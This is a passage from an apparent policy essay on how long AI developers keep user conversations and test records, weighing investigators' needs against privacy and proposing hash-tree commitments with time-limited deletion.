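Accountability and safety conflict most over users' conversations. A developer needs these records to spot a customer who is working towards a weapon, or thousands of accounts that are distilling its model. But a stolen conversation about someone's illness or marriage can harm them for decades. The jabber.ru interception lasted six months at most, but ValdikSS warned that the attacker could have downloaded the unencrypted messages that users had stored on the server over the life of their accounts, which could go back years.

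A hash tree reduces the conflict. The developer can commit to each conversation the day it happens and delete the text a month later, and the tree still verifies because it needs only the hash. The developer must also delete the salt, or someone could test a guess about what a user wrote against the hash. Once both are deleted, nobody can check the content, so lawmakers have to decide how long an investigator may need it.

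If a developer handles 100 million conversations a day and deletes nothing, a thief who breaks in after a year gets 36.5 billion of them. If it deletes each one after 30 days, the thief gets 3 billion. If the monitoring system flags one conversation in a thousand, keeping those for a full year adds at most 36.5 million, or about 1 per cent. But a short limit can hinder investigations. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign ran from May to July, so an investigator who started in August with 30 days of text would have missed most of it. Daily counts of requests per account would still have shown the pattern, and they reveal much less about anyone than the conversations do.

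How long a developer keeps records should depend on whose secrets they contain. Test results and training records are mostly about the developer, which has a reason to get rid of them after an accident, so the law should make it keep them for many years. Conversations are about people who had no say in how long the developer stores them, so a short limit with narrow exceptions is better, even though some investigations will start after the text has been deleted.
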